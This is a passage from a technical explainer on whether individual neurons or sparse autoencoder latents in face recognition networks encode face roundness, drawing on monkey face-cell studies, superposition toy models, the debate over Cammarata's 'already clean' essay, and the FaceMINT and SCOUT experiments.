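Even a template might have somewhat privileged axes, because other parts of the design can treat neurons individually. For example, many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations to a standard spread. If two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 3 and 1, normalisation makes their spreads equal, which changes the angles between templates. But if the templates are first rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons have a standard deviation of 2.24, so normalisation shrinks them equally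 and the angles stay the same.

The optimiser, the procedure that changes the weights during training, can have a similar effect. Adam, a popular optimiser, scales the change in each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam's first step is roughly proportional to (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and the step is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes, a different direction. Plain gradient descent would move in the same direction whichever axes were used. None of this makes an axis more likely to line up with roundness in particular, but a researcher should still check the template's neurons rather than assume they are meaningless.

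### Cells that measure the shape of a face

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about how monkey neurons encode face shape. The monkey temporal lobe contains several face patches, small regions where most cells respond much more to faces than to other objects. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) recorded from single cells in the middle face patch of three monkeys while showing them cartoon faces. The cartoons had 19 adjustable features with 11 settings each, and every feature changed at random every 117 milliseconds. Because the features varied independently, the effect of one could not be confounded with the effect of another.

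Of the 272 cells, 90% responded to at least one feature. The aspect ratio of the face affected the most cells, about 160 (59%), followed by the size of the irises (46%), the height of the features within the face (39%) and the distance between the eyes (31%). Only five cells responded to the shape of the nose or mouth. Cells that responded to any feature responded to 2.8 of the 19 on average, and none responded to more than eight. Many cells therefore carry information about the proportions of the face, but a typical one also responds to one or two other features.

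Most of these responses were graded. In 62% of cases, the cell fired most at one extreme of the feature, and in two thirds of those, it fired least at the opposite extreme. The firing rate of such a cell indicates how wide or narrow the face is, so a simple correlation with a roundness score would detect the cell.

The 59% figure may be too high for ordinary faces. The most extreme aspect ratios in the cartoons were outside the range of any living primate, and varying the aspect ratio changed the image more than varying any other feature. Features with larger changes tended to affect more cells, but the size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because iris size affected the second-most cells and involved one of the smallest changes. The cells' responses also depended on the rest of the face. When Freiwald and colleagues showed the varying feature alone, 14 of 49 cells stopped responding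 to it, and the others responded less strongly.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, used 2,000 realistic faces instead of cartoons. They described each face with the same kind of 50 shape and appearance numbers that Dong and colleagues later used on recognition networks. They recorded from 205 cells and found that each cell's firing rate was roughly a weighted sum of these numbers:

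firing rate = c₀ + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀

The f's describe the face, and the c's define the cell's axis, the one direction in the space of faces that the cell measures. Suppose a cell's firing rate depends only on roundness and eye height, with weights of 3 and 4. Making a face 4 units rounder raises the firing rate by 12, and lowering the eyes by 3 units reduces it by 12, so the cell fires at the same rate for the new face as for the old one. A second cell with weights of 4 and −3 would fire 25 units faster for the new face, and the two firing rates together determine both features.

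Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by designing faces for individual cells. Faces that differed only at right angles to a cell's axis produced nearly identical responses in that cell, even when they looked very different to people. A weighted sum followed by a simple curve explained 57% of the variance in the cells' responses to new faces. A model in which each cell responds most to one particular face, and less to faces that differ more from it, explained 42%.

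On average, each cell was significantly sensitive to 6.1 of the 50 numbers. Cells in the middle patches depended more on shape, and those in a patch further forward depended more on appearance. None of the numbers measures roundness alone. The first shape number, for example, combines face width, the hairline and the height of the eyes. But any cell whose axis is not at right angles to the direction for roundness would carry some information about roundness.

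In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) dispute the claim that it "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. They note that researchers had long proposed that populations of neurons represent faces, and call the rival idea of one neuron per face a straw man. They mostly question how new the finding is and what it explains, which doesn't count against the observation that single cells encode mixtures of features.

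More recent recordings suggest that a cell's axis also depends on what the animal is looking at. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) fitted one axis to each cell's responses to faces and another to its responses to objects, and found that the two axes were distinct. A cell's response to round plates or clocks might therefore be a poor predictor of its response to round faces, and it would be sensible to check for the same problem in an artificial network.

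Single cells can also match features that people would recognise. Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement*, trained a network to compress faces into a short list of numbers and reconstruct them, with a penalty that encouraged each number to vary independently of the others. Some of these numbers corresponded closely to single cells in a monkey's face patch. But a recogniser trained on identities has no such penalty, so this result gives little reason to expect its neurons to correspond so closely to single features.

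### The cartoon test in a recognition network

The monkey results are probably a better guide to hidden layers than to templates. A cell's firing rate can't go below zero, so its response has a cutoff much like a ReLU's, and the cells' axes are not arbitrary in the way a template's axes can be.

In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) made the comparison directly by running the cartoon test on a seven-layer network trained to recognise 2,622 people. They used only neurons that responded more to faces than to other objects. In the lower layers, most neurons were sensitive to a few features, mainly large-scale ones such as the aspect ratio of the face, the direction it pointed and the distance between the eyes. Neurons in the higher layers were typically sensitive to more features, including nose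 and mouth features to which the monkey cells were mostly insensitive. In every layer, most neurons had graded responses that peaked at one extreme.

Raman and Hosoya counted how many of the network's neurons were sensitive to one feature, to two, and so on, and compared these counts with those for the monkey cells. The cosine similarity was 0.82 in the first layer but only 0.49 in the seventh. This fits the idea that features become more mixed towards the end of a recogniser, but it doesn't show that the first layer measures face shape in any useful sense. A neuron there detects something simple, such as an edge, in a small part of the image. Widening a cartoon face can move its outline into that part, which changes the neuron's activation even though the neuron receives no input from the rest of the face. Shifting the face slightly or changing its size would show whether the neuron responds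 to the face's proportions or just to the position of an edge.

Shape also lost ground to surface appearance in the higher layers. For each neuron, Raman and Hosoya measured sensitivity to the shape numbers (S) and to the appearance numbers (A), and calculated

shape preference = (S − A) / (S + A)

The average preference for shape over appearance was 0.12 in the first layer and −0.27 in the seventh, compared with 0.29 in the monkeys' middle patches. The researchers suggest that shape may be relatively unimportant for telling people apart, so training does little to develop sensitivity to it. But at −0.27, sensitivity to shape is still 57% as large as sensitivity to appearance, so even the top layer could readily encode roundness.

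The overall pattern was similar in a network trained on general photographs and in one trained on flowers. Sensitivity to the aspect ratio of a cartoon face may therefore come partly from features useful for seeing almost anything. Showing that a face recognition network learned to respond to roundness because roundness helps to identify people would require a stronger or more specific response than in networks not trained to identify people.

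## Why do some neurons respond to unrelated things, and does that rule out reading them one by one?

The best-known neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an object classifier from 2014. (Work on this network usually calls a whole channel a neuron.) Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responded to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualisation showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared shape, so they rejected the idea that it was detecting something the three had in common. Neurons like this are called polysemantic.

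A polysemantic neuron can still be informative, but you can't tell from its activation alone which of its triggers was in the image. How much this matters depends on the images. A neuron that responded to round faces and car wheels would cause little trouble in a face recogniser, which receives only cropped faces. A neuron that responded to very round faces and eyepatches might cause more. Suppose 10% of the people in a collection have very round faces and 0.1% wear an eyepatch. When the neuron is active, the face is very round about 99% of the time. Among eye clinic patients, 30% of whom wear a patch, the face is very round only 27% of the time when the neuron is active.

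Polysemantic neurons don't rule out reading neurons one by one, as long as they are uncommon or their triggers are known. Researchers disagree about how common they are and why they exist.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to squeeze a list of features, x, into a smaller number of neurons, h, and then reconstruct the list:

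h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the table W is the direction for one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training reduced the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. A network with five features and two neurons stored only the two most important features when every feature was always present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

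An example with three features shows why rarity matters. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

very round face = (1, 0)

eyepatch = (−0.5, 0.87)

face paint = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Round face reads as | Eyepatch reads as | Face paint reads as |
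|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyepatch | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Face paint | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Round face and eyepatch | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone can be read perfectly. When two occur together, each is read at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Fitting in the third feature causes this interference.

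Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error, added up over the three features, is then

error with sharing = 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³

The network could instead give two of the features a neuron each and always predict the average for the third, which would produce an error of p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of images in which each feature is present. Sharing neurons produces a lower error than this when each feature is present in 5% of images (0.004 versus 0.048), but a higher one when each is present in half of them (0.56 versus 0.25). The errors are equal when p is one third.

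Letting features overlap can add many more features when there are more neurons. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that n neurons can hold only n features without overlap, but roughly e^(Cn) if some overlap is acceptable, where C depends on how much.

In the example, neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 responds to eyepatches and face paint in opposite directions. The features have nothing in common except that they are rare, and any three rare features could have been used instead. If real networks work like this, knowing one feature that a neuron responds to does little to help predict the others. This worry led many researchers to stop reading neurons directly and to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

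By the same reasoning, roundness is unlikely to be stored this way. Every face has some degree of roundness, so it would constantly interfere with any feature that shared its neurons. Judging by the toy models, a feature like this gets a direction mostly to itself if it is important enough, and is otherwise left out. But a network could store roundness in steps, with separate features for slightly, moderately and very round faces. Each of these would be present in only some faces, so it could share neurons with less interference.

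### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. In the previous section's rotation example, two neurons each responded to both roundness and eye spacing, even though there were no more features than neurons. The features' directions were at right angles to each other but didn't line up with the neurons.

A neuron can also seem polysemantic because people have described it badly. If a neuron detects circles, someone who labels the images that activate it by object will report that it responds to oranges, clocks and babies' faces. The neuron responds only to their shared shape, which the object names don't describe.

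To demonstrate superposition, a researcher would have to show that a layer holds more features than it has neurons, and that later layers can recover those features separately. Finding that a strange mix of images activates a neuron most strongly doesn't establish either of these.

### The challenge to the classic examples

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors on the InceptionV1 work, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that both of these mistakes had affected the field's best-known evidence. The essay argues that Cammarata and other researchers had misread the classic examples and that most neurons in modern networks can be understood directly. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of AI models, calls the essay "a working hypothesis".

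*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new account of neuron 4e:55, in which the neuron detects V shapes. It responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the noses of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Earlier visualisations had misled researchers because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the optimisation added whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to stay closer to how real photographs activate the neuron. They also found that round things suppressed the neuron most, including balls, wheels and round faces.

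This is the closest example in the debate to a roundness neuron, and it shows how easily a researcher could miss one. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron, so a round face with a value of −5 before the ReLU and a blank wall with a value of −0.1 would both produce an activation of zero. To find such a neuron in a face recogniser, a researcher would need to record the values before the ReLU. The next layer receives only the zero, so it can't use this neuron to tell a round face from anything else that isn't V-shaped.

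The new reading is plausible, especially since Geirhos and colleagues have shown that feature visualisations can be badly misleading. But it must also explain the furry legs that Olah and colleagues reported. A good test would use drawings of plain V shapes and circles, without cats or cars, much as Olah and colleagues used drawn curves to test curve detectors.

The second classic example was a circuit, meaning a group of neurons and the connections between them. Olah and colleagues had found a car detector that fed into several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They took this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and that nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. According to 高, the "dog" neurons detect whether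 something is symmetrical and facing the camera, which applies to both dogs and cars. A face recogniser might have similar neurons for frontal faces.

### Retraining the network

Two reinterpreted examples aren't enough to establish what most neurons do. Cammarata's broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% were in the last layer of the retrained network, which had the same size and training data but newer design features that help deep layers learn.

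Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, whereas in the larger networks different neurons responded to different cars. If a shortage of neurons normally led to superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should have responded to unrelated things instead.

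A harsher test used a single early layer, the one that 高 says detects curves. Cammarata cut it from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer had no bypass, so all the information had to pass through those 10. All 10 were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to round shapes and replaced a more complicated set of round-shape detectors.

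Two of the ten neurons were used for round shapes, which is encouraging for anyone looking for roundness, although an early neuron in an object classifier is more likely to detect a ring or a dot than the outline of a face. The experiment is weaker evidence against superposition, because curves and circles are common in photographs and the toy models predict that features share neurons when they are rare. Among common features, the models also predict that a network with too few neurons will keep the most important ones and drop finer distinctions.

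The 99–100% figure may not hold for face recognition either. The retrained networks learned to name objects, so a neuron near the output that responds to cars matches an existing word. A face recogniser learns to name individuals, so its last layers might contain neurons that respond to a few hundred people who share a likeness we may have no word for. Diniz and Schwartz suspected that the last layers of their recogniser had begun to specialise in identities.

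### Offshoots

Some neurons still respond to an odd assortment of things, which Cammarata mostly attributes to a process called recursive generalisation. As training continues, a neuron starts also responding to something related to what it first detected, then to something related to that. In a language model, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 高's image example, a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. Each step has a reason, even though rapeseed and broccoli look like an arbitrary pair.

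A roundness neuron could develop in the same way. It might respond first to wide cheeks, then also to double chins, and then to babies, even thin-faced ones. Someone who saw only the final network would find its top images inconsistent. We could test this account by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the neuron began responding to these triggers one after another.

A chain of associations can connect almost any two things, especially if people build it after seeing the images, so finding one is weak evidence for the idea. Eyepatches, for example, can be linked to round faces because both appear in pictures of toddlers with a lazy eye. The idea needs to be tested with predictions made in advance. A researcher could describe a neuron from half of the images and use the description to predict the neuron's activations on the other half. Correct predictions would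 be good evidence that the description wasn't just made up to fit the first half.

### The objections

MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and collected reactions from other researchers. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of that coverage, reports three sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and says the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*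 (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's objection is mostly that somebody could label every neuron in a network correctly and still not know how millions of them work together to produce an answer. That is a serious problem for AI safety, but a search for face roundness requires much less understanding of the network. Nanda's complaint about "readable" matters more here. Cammarata concedes that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of the weaker activations a researcher includes. Including weak activations tends to add related triggers. Researchers can't ignore these activations when studying a graded feature such as roundness, because most faces are neither very round nor very long.

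An older paper, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), applied sparse autoencoders to that network's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent in any single neuron. They filled gaps in the range of angles that the known detectors covered. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Since a jawline is a curve, this suggests that a neuron-by-neuron search could miss part of how a network represents face shape. 高 reports Cammarata's reply that sparse autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, so the method may have created some of them. But that wouldn't explain why the new detectors fitted the gaps so neatly. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata still considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons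 matter.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that one of the original reasons for studying networks' internals was to predict what they would do in unfamiliar situations. A description that works well on celebrity portraits could fail on surveillance footage, where faces are blurred, tilted and partly hidden. The eyepatch example shows the same problem on a small scale.

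### Follow-ups on language models

Most of the newer measurements come from language models, whose neurons process text and may behave differently from those in a face recogniser. In a preliminary check of one such model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of another model's neurons, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's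 output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, again limiting the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In one family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So single neurons can be fairly readable even though each prediction depends on many of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a reason to expect a probe to predict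 roundness better than the best single neuron would.

### What each view predicts for roundness

If Cammarata is right about face recognisers too, some hidden layer should contain a neuron for something like "wide face". In a small network, that neuron might respond to full cheeks, broad jaws and short chins, while a larger network might have a separate neuron for each. Under superposition, a neuron would respond both to round faces and to something unrelated, such as eyepatches. Alternatively, there may be no neuron dedicated to roundness, and many may each encode a little of it. This seems likely in templates, where the rotation argument applies.

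Each possibility would leave different traces.

| Test | "Wide face" neuron | Superposition | No dedicated neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render faces that differ only in roundness | One or a few neurons change a lot | A few neurons change a lot | Many neurons change slightly |
| Look for the neuron's other triggers | Related, such as double chins | Unrelated, such as eyepatches | Many other facial features |
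| Retrain from new random weights | Similar triggers return together | The unrelated triggers change | Still no dedicated neuron |
| Retrain with more neurons | The neuron splits into narrower ones | The unrelated triggers separate | Roundness may stay spread out |

The first test can identify the third possibility but can't separate the other two, since a neuron in superposition might still track roundness well on rendered faces without eyepatches. Looking for other triggers helps, but people have to judge whether those triggers are related, and the two sides disagree about that judgement.

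Retraining the network is a test that depends less on anyone's judgement. If a network packs features together only because they rarely interfere, many pairings would work almost equally well, so different random starting weights should produce different ones. If the triggers are related, the same pairings should recur. Diniz and Schwartz have already trained six copies of one recogniser. If a neuron responded to round faces and double chins in all six, that would favour Cammarata's view. If round faces shared a neuron with eyepatches in one copy, face paint in another and headscarves in a third, that would favour superposition.

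However, some pairs of unrelated features interfere so little that superposition might produce them repeatedly. Babies and beards, for example, almost never occur in the same face, so a network might often store them in the same neuron. For a pair like that, the researcher would have to look at the next layer. Under superposition, neurons there should combine several neurons' outputs to tell the baby from the beard. Cammarata looked for this kind of combination in the car and dog circuit and didn't find it.

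## Can a sparse autoencoder isolate face roundness?

Nobody has reported a sparse autoencoder latent for face roundness. The closest is a latent that researchers labelled "Overweight", which responds to wide faces in the templates of one recognition network. Sparse autoencoders may also be poorly suited to isolating roundness, because it varies by degree and they tend to split such features among several latents.

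### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a template x, the encoder first calculates the latents' activations:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Each row of the table E holds one latent's weights, so a latent is a weighted sum of the template's numbers, much like a linear probe, with negative results set to zero. The constants b and c are learned too. The decoder then rebuilds the template:

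x′ = Dz + b

Each column of D is one latent's direction, known as its dictionary vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many latents.

The earlier superposition example, with its three directions for a very round face, an eyepatch and face paint, shows why the penalty matters. The latents (1, 0, 0) rebuild a round face perfectly, but so do (2, 1, 1), because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second.

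The penalty also makes activations too small. If only the first latent is active, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature with a true strength of 1 gets an activation of 0.9. Newer designs are meant to avoid this. A gated autoencoder computes separately which latents are active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first step. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations and has no such penalty.

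Training requires no roundness scores, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each latent represents. The method suits templates, whose axes may be arbitrary, because rotating the templates would only rotate the dictionary vectors. An autoencoder could therefore in principle find a roundness direction even if it is spread over all 512 neurons.

### The "Overweight" latent

Researchers developed these autoencoders mainly for language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended them to general vision networks. Rot and Grm (2024), in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the gated type to face recognition. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) did a larger follow-up in *FaceMINT*, a software library for studying recognition networks. They trained four types of autoencoder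 on templates from AdaFace, a convolutional network, and SwinFace, a transformer. The templates came from about 17 million photographs, and each autoencoder had 65,536 latents, or 128 for every number in the template.

| Autoencoder | Active latents per face, AdaFace | Active latents per face, SwinFace |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 445 | 206 |
| Gated | 342 | 301 |
| Top-k | 400 | 200 |
| JumpReLU | 941 | 245 |

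All eight autoencoders rebuilt the templates almost perfectly. The "Overweight" latent comes from the one with 941 active latents, and rebuilding a template is not hard with that many, because a template has only 512 numbers. A dictionary with one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values could rebuild any template exactly with at most 512 active latents, without revealing anything new.

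Rot and colleagues tried to interpret a sample of 200 latents from each autoencoder, about 0.3% of the total. Two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that most activated each latent, and a latent counted as interpretable only if they agreed on what it represented. Relatively few latents met this standard. The 16 published examples include infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses and large foreheads.

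The sampling would probably have missed a latent that tracks roundness across its whole range, because Rot and colleagues chose latents active on between 0.001% and 0.1% of the photographs. If roundness follows a bell curve, a latent active only on the roundest 0.1% of faces detects faces more than 3 standard deviations rounder than average. A latent that rises steadily with roundness would be active on far more faces. Rot and colleagues also looked at some latents active on more than 10% of photographs, but saw no pattern in the images for the overwhelming majority. A gradual change in face shape would be easy to miss in such a large and varied set.

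They then asked 89 people to describe in their own words what each latent's strongest images had in common.

| Latent | People who named the same concept |
|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 99% |
| Infants | 98% |
| Mouth obstructed | 96% |
| Bindi (a dot worn on the forehead) | 89% |
| Overweight | 60% |
| Squinting | 25% |
| Red cheeks | 19% |
| Large forehead | 17% |

The four lowest results are all for features that vary by degree. Every face has a forehead, so viewers have to notice that these foreheads are larger than usual, whereas a bindi is either present or absent. Roundness would probably be hard to name for the same reason. The result for "Overweight" also depends on how answers were marked. Rot and colleagues accepted answers that mentioned a similar concept, and "round faces" may or may not have counted as one.

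There is better evidence that the latent responds to something like weight. Rot and colleagues used CLIP to estimate the probability that the person in each photograph was overweight. All 256 of the latent's strongest images scored above 0.8, but only 2 of its 256 weakest did. The strongest images included both men and women, so the latent isn't just detecting men, as a classifier trained on CelebA's Chubby label might. However, the strongest images came from only 87 people, compared with 201 for the weakest, and one person appeared in 31 of them.

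None of this separates roundness from body weight. The weakest images are also close to a random sample, because a latent this sparse has zero activation on nearly every face. The comparison is therefore between very heavy faces and ordinary ones and doesn't show how the latent responds to moderately round faces. Testing thin people with round faces and heavy people with long ones would be more useful.

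### Does a stable count mean clean separation?

Rot and colleagues also edited photographs to remove a feature and checked whether its latent switched off. They made 62 edits that removed a bindi and 16 of each other kind. None of the edits changed the shape of the face.

| Edit | Latent's activation, before → after | Active latents, before → after | Similarity of the two templates |
|---|---|---|---|
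| Remove beard | 1.67 → 0.00 | 942 → 940 | 0.73 |
| Add hair to a bald head | 0.47 → 0.02 | 199 → 199 | 0.75 |
| Remove baseball cap | 1.52 → 0.00 | 942 → 941 | 0.68 |
| Remove eyeglasses | 0.17 → 0.002 | 302 → 300 | 0.88 |
| Remove bindi | 1.73 → 0.39 | 942 → 941 | 0.58 |

The activations fell as expected, which is good evidence that these latents respond to the features named. But Rot and colleagues also conclude that the autoencoder had separated the feature cleanly from everything else. The number of active latents usually fell by about one, which they take to mean that only the latent in question had switched off.

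The count can't show this because it leaves out which latents are active and how strongly. If latents 3, 7 and 9 are active before an edit and latents 3 and 12 after it, the count falls by one although three latents have changed. The latent for bald men also comes from a top-k autoencoder, which fixes the count in advance. The JumpReLU counts are nearly constant too, with a standard deviation of only 1 across photographs of different bearded men. This may be because about 940 latents are active on almost every face and differ only in strength.

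The template similarities suggest that removing the beards changed much more than one latent. It turned the templates by about 43 degrees (cosine similarity 0.73). The beard latent's activation was 1.67, and the templates had a length of about 22. If dictionary vectors have length 1, as they usually do, switching off this latent alone would turn a template by less than 5 degrees. Other latents must have switched on or off, or changed strength, to produce most of the change.

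That doesn't make the beard latent a bad one. Removing a beard exposes the chin and jaw, so other latents ought to respond. To measure separation, though, one would have to compare the latents themselves, for example with

overlap = latents active both before and after / latents active before or after

and also compare the strengths of those that stay active. For a roundness edit, the comparison could show whether the latents for age, sex and weight had changed too.

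### Searching by description

Todorov and colleagues start from a description instead of a latent. Their system, SCOUT, uses much smaller dictionaries, with 8,192 latents and an average of 32 active per face. For a concept such as "bald", CLIP scores all the training photographs against several phrases, and the 1,024 highest-scoring and 1,024 lowest-scoring photographs become the positive and negative examples. Each latent then gets a score:

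selectivity = share of positive examples that activate it − share of negative examples that activate it

A latent active on 40% of the round faces and 2% of the long ones would have a selectivity of 0.38 for roundness. SCOUT keeps the ten most selective latents and, for each one, selects the 10,000 photographs that activate it most, with only one photograph per person. A latent passes if CLIP classifies at least 80% of its photographs as positive.

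Both rules work better for baldness than for roundness. Selectivity ignores how strongly a latent is active, so a latent that is active on every face, but more strongly on rounder ones, would score zero. The examples are also extreme, since 1,024 photographs are only about 0.006% of the collection. The 80% rule is demanding only for a rare feature. If CLIP classified 75% of all faces as round using the phrases it was given, a latent unrelated to roundness would reach about 75% by chance.

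To test a latent, Todorov and colleagues add its dictionary vector to a template:

edited template = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

The vector d is the dictionary vector scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. A decoder turns the edited template into a picture, and CLIP scores the picture with a new set of phrases. An α of 0.4 raised the baldness score by 0.28 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the recogniser. Stronger edits raised it by 0.92, while the edited template kept a similarity of 0.91 to the original. Two systems that edit the image rather than the template achieved similar gains, but with similarities of only 0.49 and 0.55.

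Part of SCOUT's advantage follows from the formula. When d is at right angles to the template, the similarity is 1/√(1 + α²), or 0.93 for an α of 0.4, whatever d represents. The high similarity shows that the edit was small. It is more interesting that such a small edit made the decoded faces look bald. In the matching test described earlier, which used an α of 1 and a lenient threshold, missed matches rose by at most 0.50 percentage points.

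CLIP selects the examples, checks the latents and scores the edited pictures. Using new phrases at the end guards against effects specific to the original wording, but not against errors in how CLIP represents a concept. If CLIP confuses round faces with heavy or young ones, all three steps could favor the wrong latent. The decoders could also mislead, because they were trained on real photographs and might add a double chin whenever they widen a face. Todorov and colleagues compared two independently trained decoders on four concepts, and the scores rose with both, so the effects probably aren't specific to one decoder. But both could have learned the same association between wide faces and weight. Measuring the width and height of the decoded faces would at least remove the dependence on CLIP.

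SCOUT's small dictionaries also lose a lot of information. The cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt templates was between 0.77 and 0.83 for the four recognisers, compared with 0.9998 or higher for the top-k autoencoders in FaceMINT. At 0.77, even the best rescaling of the rebuilt template leaves

1 − 0.77² = 0.41

or 41% of the original's squared length, unexplained. The published error of 0.0008 looks much smaller because it appears to be an average over 512 numbers, and 512 × 0.0008 is again 0.41. Two different photographs of the same person had an average similarity of 0.71 in the network that Leroy and colleagues measured, so the rebuilt template is almost as far from the original as another photograph of that person would be.

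Todorov and colleagues accept this loss because they want a short list of concepts to search, and they edit the original template rather than the rebuilt one. But roundness could easily lie in the missing 41%, in which case SCOUT would find no latent for it even though a linear probe could read it from the template. The concepts they discuss by name include baldness, smiling, eyeglasses and East Asian appearance, but none is a face shape.

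The FaceMINT and SCOUT experiments used only templates, although selective neurons for facial attributes seem to be more common in the middle layers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) shows how one could study a hidden layer. Sharma treated each position in the 7 by 7 grid of an aircraft classifier's last convolutional stage as a separate example, with 768 activations. Some latents responded to recognisable parts such as cockpits and windows. Others were mixed. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on Boeing 737s. In a face recogniser, this approach might find a latent for the curve of a cheek, but a single position might not contain information about the whole outline.

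### Would another dictionary contain the same latent?

Earlier studies found that autoencoders trained on the same data learned different latents when only their random starting weights differed. If a roundness latent appeared in one autoencoder but not in another, it would be hard to argue that the face recognition network itself contains that feature.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the problem is less serious than it seems. They trained autoencoders of nine sizes on two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers, much as a recogniser turns a face into a template. They counted two latents as a match if their dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text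 shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Latents for common features were more likely to recur, as their theory predicts.

These results come from text, and the comparisons varied the size and the data rather than just the starting weights. But the same check would be quick for faces, since Todorov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 20 minutes on one graphics card. An experimenter could train ten and trust a roundness latent only if most of them contained it.

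The size of the dictionary causes two further problems. A broad latent in a small dictionary can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so "round face" becomes "round face with full cheeks" and "round face with a short chin". A narrower latent can also absorb part of a broader one, which then stays inactive when it should be active.

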